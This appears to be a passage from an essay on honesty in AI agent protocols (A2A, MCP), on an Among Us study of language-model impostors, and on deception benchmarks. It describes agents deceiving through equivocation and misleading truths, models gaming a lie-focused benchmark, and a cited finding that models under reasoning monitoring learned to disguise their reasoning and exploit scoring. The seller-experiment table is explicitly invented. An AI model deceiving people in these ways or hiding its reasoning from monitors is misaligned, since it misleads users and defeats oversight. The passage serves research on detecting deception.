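A sincerity condition would also fit badly with A2A's guiding principles, under which agents work together without having to share their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent sees another agent's self-description, a task's identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's memory, model or plan. A2A's task states are public, as commitments are, but they record a job's progress, with values such as "completed", "failed" or "rejected", and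 don't make the seller answerable for p.

The nearest thing to an honesty rule concerns the skills agents advertise. An A2A agent publishes a card listing its skills, and Google Cloud says clients should be able to count on the agent to perform any listed skill. The card can carry a digital signature, but this doesn't show that the agent has the skills.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines three kinds of message. A client sends a request to start an operation, the server returns a response, and either side can send a one-way notification. "Request" also names a speech act, but here it only marks a message's place in the exchange. A client could use a request to ask a question, place an order or file a false report. The specification has no sincerity condition for these messages either.

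MCP does require a label on each successful response, and it can make an evasion look like an answer. The value "input_required" means that the server needs more information, and "complete" means that the response contains the final content. Suppose b's program asks the seller's server whether the car has been in an accident, and the server returns "It passed its inspection last month", marked "complete". In a commitment system like Fornara and Colombetti's, b's question would still be open, but the MCP label means that the server has finished with it.

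The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) puts the name of the requested operation in the message's header, so that a gateway can route or block requests without reading their contents. Such a gateway could stop the seller's program from calling a forbidden tool, but it wouldn't stop a misleading sentence, because the sentence is in the contents it doesn't read.

Servers can also label their own tools. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) suggest that software might automatically approve a tool marked as read-only if it comes from a trusted server, but ask the user to confirm before running one marked as destructive. The trust condition is essential because a server designed to delete files unnoticed would mark its tool as read-only, just as a lying agent would send "inform" rather than "lie".

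### Bringing message types back

Some recent designs restore message types with fixed meanings. For example, Mallick and Chebolu's µACP defines *tell* so that the sender must believe what it says. In Ben Khaled and Monticolo's G2CP, *inform* commits the sender only to what a shared database contains.

µACP's definition, like FIPA's, excludes the lie about the accident but not the misleading truth about the inspection. G2CP makes insinuation harder, because agents exchange database operations instead of English sentences, and "If you buy next door, have the mileage checked" gets its force from its wording. But the seller can still send the inspection record without the accident record. Restricting the content therefore does more against hints than adding a type does, and it still leaves the seller free to choose which truths to send.

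Message types are more useful against evasions. Suppose the rules allow only three replies to b's question about accidents: inform p, inform ¬p, or refuse. The remark about the inspection is then invalid, and b's program can reject it without working out the seller's intention. The seller has to lie, admit the accident or refuse to answer, and a refusal would make most buyers suspicious. The US Supreme Court thought the lawyer questioning Bronston should have challenged his evasion with a follow-up question, and here the program challenges the evasion automatically.

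Developers don't need FIPA's types for this, because an A2A message can contain structured data. The buyer's program could request a form with one field for accidents and accept only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

However, a form covers only the questions somebody thought to put on it. When the seller volunteers a remark about the dealer next door, the remark isn't a reply to anything. The two agents could agree to exchange only forms, but they would lose much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive as agents.

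Agents can also write freely while a second model labels each remark afterwards. Researchers have used this method to study how language models deceive each other. Their results show what a ban on false statements might miss and how unreliable the labels can be.

### A thousand games of Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play a text version of *Among Us*, a game of hidden roles. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and the rest are impostors, who kill crewmates and try not to get caught. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once they equal the remaining crewmates in number.

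The language model Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games, 100 in each of 11 set-ups with four to eight players and different numbers of impostors. The impostors received their role, the rules and a description of what they could see, but no instructions on how to deceive. In meetings they could do nothing but speak, and each meeting had three rounds of discussion before the vote.

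Another model, Gemini, then labelled the 34,882 usable remarks from the meetings. It classified 98% as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next," which are meant to get the hearer to do something. Representatives, which present something as true, made up only 1.7% of the impostors' remarks and 0.5% of the crewmates'.

Gemini also labelled the remarks by type of deception:

| Label | Meaning | Share of remarks labelled deceptive |
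|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal wording that misleads | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Stating something the speaker knows is false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Missing | Text too broken to classify | 6.0% |

None of this had a reliable effect on who won. Equivocation made up 93.4% of the deceptive remarks in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither the number of deceptive remarks of each type nor how much the agents talked predicted the winner. Crews won more often when they ejected more players and when they faced fewer impostors.

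Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training explains the pattern, because it penalises open falsehoods but often rewards hedging and leaving out uncertain details. If they are right, these agents have already been trained under something like a ban on lying, and they became vague in response. The speech-act labels add a further problem for the ban, because "Let's all check Electrical next" is neither true nor false, even if the speaker has just left a body in Storage and wants everyone to go the other way. A rule against false statements would apply to less than 2% of what the impostors said.

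### Deceptive or just vague?

The speech-act labels are too unstable to support that conclusion. Gemini labelled the full set three times, and all three labels matched for only 40.9% of the remarks. Milkowski and Weninger call this minor variation, but it conflicts with their main figure of 98% directives. If Gemini had labelled 98% of the remarks as directives every time, all three labels would have matched for at least 94% of them, because only 2% in each run would have had another label. In at least one run, Gemini must have labelled about a fifth or more of the remarks as something else.

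A small check against human judgement raises the same doubt. Two people labelled 50 of the remarks and agreed on 72% of them. If each had found 98% directives, they would have agreed on at least 96%. Many remarks probably do more than one thing, as in "I saw Red in Storage, so let's vote Red out", which is both a report and a proposal. A labeller who can choose only one label has to ignore the other. An agent that used such labels to decide which messages a ban on lying covers would often miss such reports.

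The deception labels were more consistent, with all three runs agreeing on 87.2% of the remarks. In a separate check of 50 remarks, Gemini agreed with human judgements 86% of the time. But consistent labels don't necessarily identify deception. One of the paper's examples of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". An impostor might say this to avoid an awkward question, but a crewmate who was near Storage and saw nothing might also say it.

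Crewmates have no role to hide, so their remarks can be used to check the deception labels. Milkowski and Weninger's plot of deception types by role shows that Gemini labelled crewmates' remarks as deceptive too. They report that equivocation dominated throughout, but they don't give the rates for each role in the text. None of the four labels in the table is for an honest remark. If Gemini had to choose one of them, it would probably have labelled a crewmate's honest uncertainty as equivocation. The 91.2% may therefore largely measure how vague Llama 3.2's remarks are. Milkowski and Weninger have published their prompts and data, so other researchers could compare the two roles directly.

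The evidence that impostors became more evasive under pressure is also weak. Games with more ejections had more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57), but every ejection requires a meeting, and more meetings mean more remarks of every kind. Suspicion did not clearly push impostors towards factual claims either. Representatives made up 1.2% of their remarks before an ejection, compared with 1.7% overall.

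Finally, the experiment didn't vary the supposed cause of the result. Every player was the same model with the same training, and no version of the game penalised false statements. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, may have been vague only because it lost track of where everyone was.

In Casey and colleagues' room game, much more recent models also deceived mostly through silence and bad proposals rather than false statements. A proposal to enter a room is a directive, so this result supports the idea that a ban on false statements can miss most of the deception in a game. It doesn't show that a ban causes agents to deceive this way, because they didn't compare agents with and without a ban.

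Models lie readily in other situations, as they did in Ren and colleagues' MASK tests. Those tests press a model to make a statement, such as a company's press release, whereas an agent in the room game could say nothing. So how often a model lies may depend largely on whether its task calls for a factual claim. When b asks a seller directly about accidents, the seller's situation is closer to the press release than to the room game.

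### What the benchmarks test

If developers judge honesty mainly by counting false statements, their tests will have the same gap as the ban on lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, measured this gap by classifying 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. They define deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, so they don't need to settle what a model believes or intends.

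The taxonomy sorts deceptive output partly by how it misleads. Fabrication produces false content, omission leaves out relevant truths, and pragmatic distortion misleads with statements that are technically true. In the car dealer example, denying the accident is fabrication, keeping quiet about it is omission, and mentioning the inspection instead is pragmatic distortion. The advice about the mileage fits the taxonomy only if the dealer next door is honest. If he does turn back odometers, the seller has given b a true belief, and the taxonomy gives no reason to include the remark.

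All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes it the main subject. One includes misdirection in the hidden-role game Werewolf, another covers models that flatter users by accepting how they frame a situation, and the third covers unethical persuasion methods.

Shi and colleagues give a practical reason for the gap. A tester can check a false statement against the facts, but testing for omission requires deciding what the model should have said, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires judging what a reader would infer. They propose writing parallel versions of existing tests. A benchmark that tests whether a model states a fact correctly could also test whether the model mentions the other relevant facts and whether its wording would mislead.

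A model can improve its score on a test for false statements without misleading people any less. On MASK, one of the benchmarks in the survey, a model would score better if it learned to answer awkward questions with irrelevant truths, since these don't contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally. Shi and colleagues think that systems with a reason to deceive may come to prefer misleading truths, because these are the hardest to detect and penalise. The lack of benchmarks for misleading truths makes this prediction difficult to check.

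Measures of induced false belief, such as Abdulhai and colleagues' belief misalignment, avoid part of the problem because they would register b's mistake about the accident however the seller caused it. Reading a model's reasoning might reveal a plan to mislead, but Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained under such monitoring learned to disguise their reasoning and kept exploiting flaws in how they were scored.

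### An experiment with and without a ban

A direct test would train copies of the same model as car sellers, penalising some of them for every false statement and leaving the rest alone. The researchers would know each car's history and would record the buyers' beliefs before and after each conversation. Here are invented results for 100 crashed cars, assuming that a denial fools 80% of buyers and a misleading truth fools half:

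| | Denials | Misleading truths | Admissions | Buyers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 10 | 30 | 53 |
| Penalty, and sellers become more honest | 10 | 10 | 80 | 13 |
| Penalty, and sellers switch to misleading truths | 10 | 60 | 30 | 38 |

The last two rows would have the same number of false statements, so only the buyers' beliefs can distinguish them. The last row also shows that a ban can help buyers even if sellers get around it. With these numbers, every seller who stops lying starts misleading instead, yet 15 fewer buyers are fooled because misleading truths don't work as well as lies. If sellers fooled 80% of buyers whether they lied or misled, the number fooled in the last row would rise to 56, and the ban would have made things slightly worse for buyers.

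 The ban itself could cause this, since sellers under it would have more reason to practise.

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, raising only the penalty for untruth leaves the buyer knowing less. Raising the penalty for deception, that is, for leaving the buyer with false beliefs, has the opposite effect. The experiment could add this second penalty as a further comparison, to check whether language models respond in the same way.

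To test message types as well, the researchers could have half of the buyers accept free text and the other half insist on a yes-or-no field for accidents. If message types limit evasions, the field should lead to fewer misleading truths about accidents. It should have little effect on misleading truths about anything the buyers didn't ask about, such as a repaired flood leak.

The experiment would also need sellers of undamaged cars, in the role of the crewmates. If raters who didn't know which cars had crashed found both groups equally evasive, the ratings would be measuring vagueness. Testing several models would show whether the result depends on one developer's training, and putting the same ban in the sellers' instructions would show whether training matters at all.

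Insinuations need a separate test because they can be sincere. The researchers could tell every seller a claim about the dealer next door that is true in half of the cases, then ask buyers how much they trust that dealer. They could also show the conversation to observers and ask whether the seller had accused the dealer of anything. If sellers under the ban still made buyers distrust honest dealers as often as before, and observers still found no accusation, the ban would have had no effect on insinuation.
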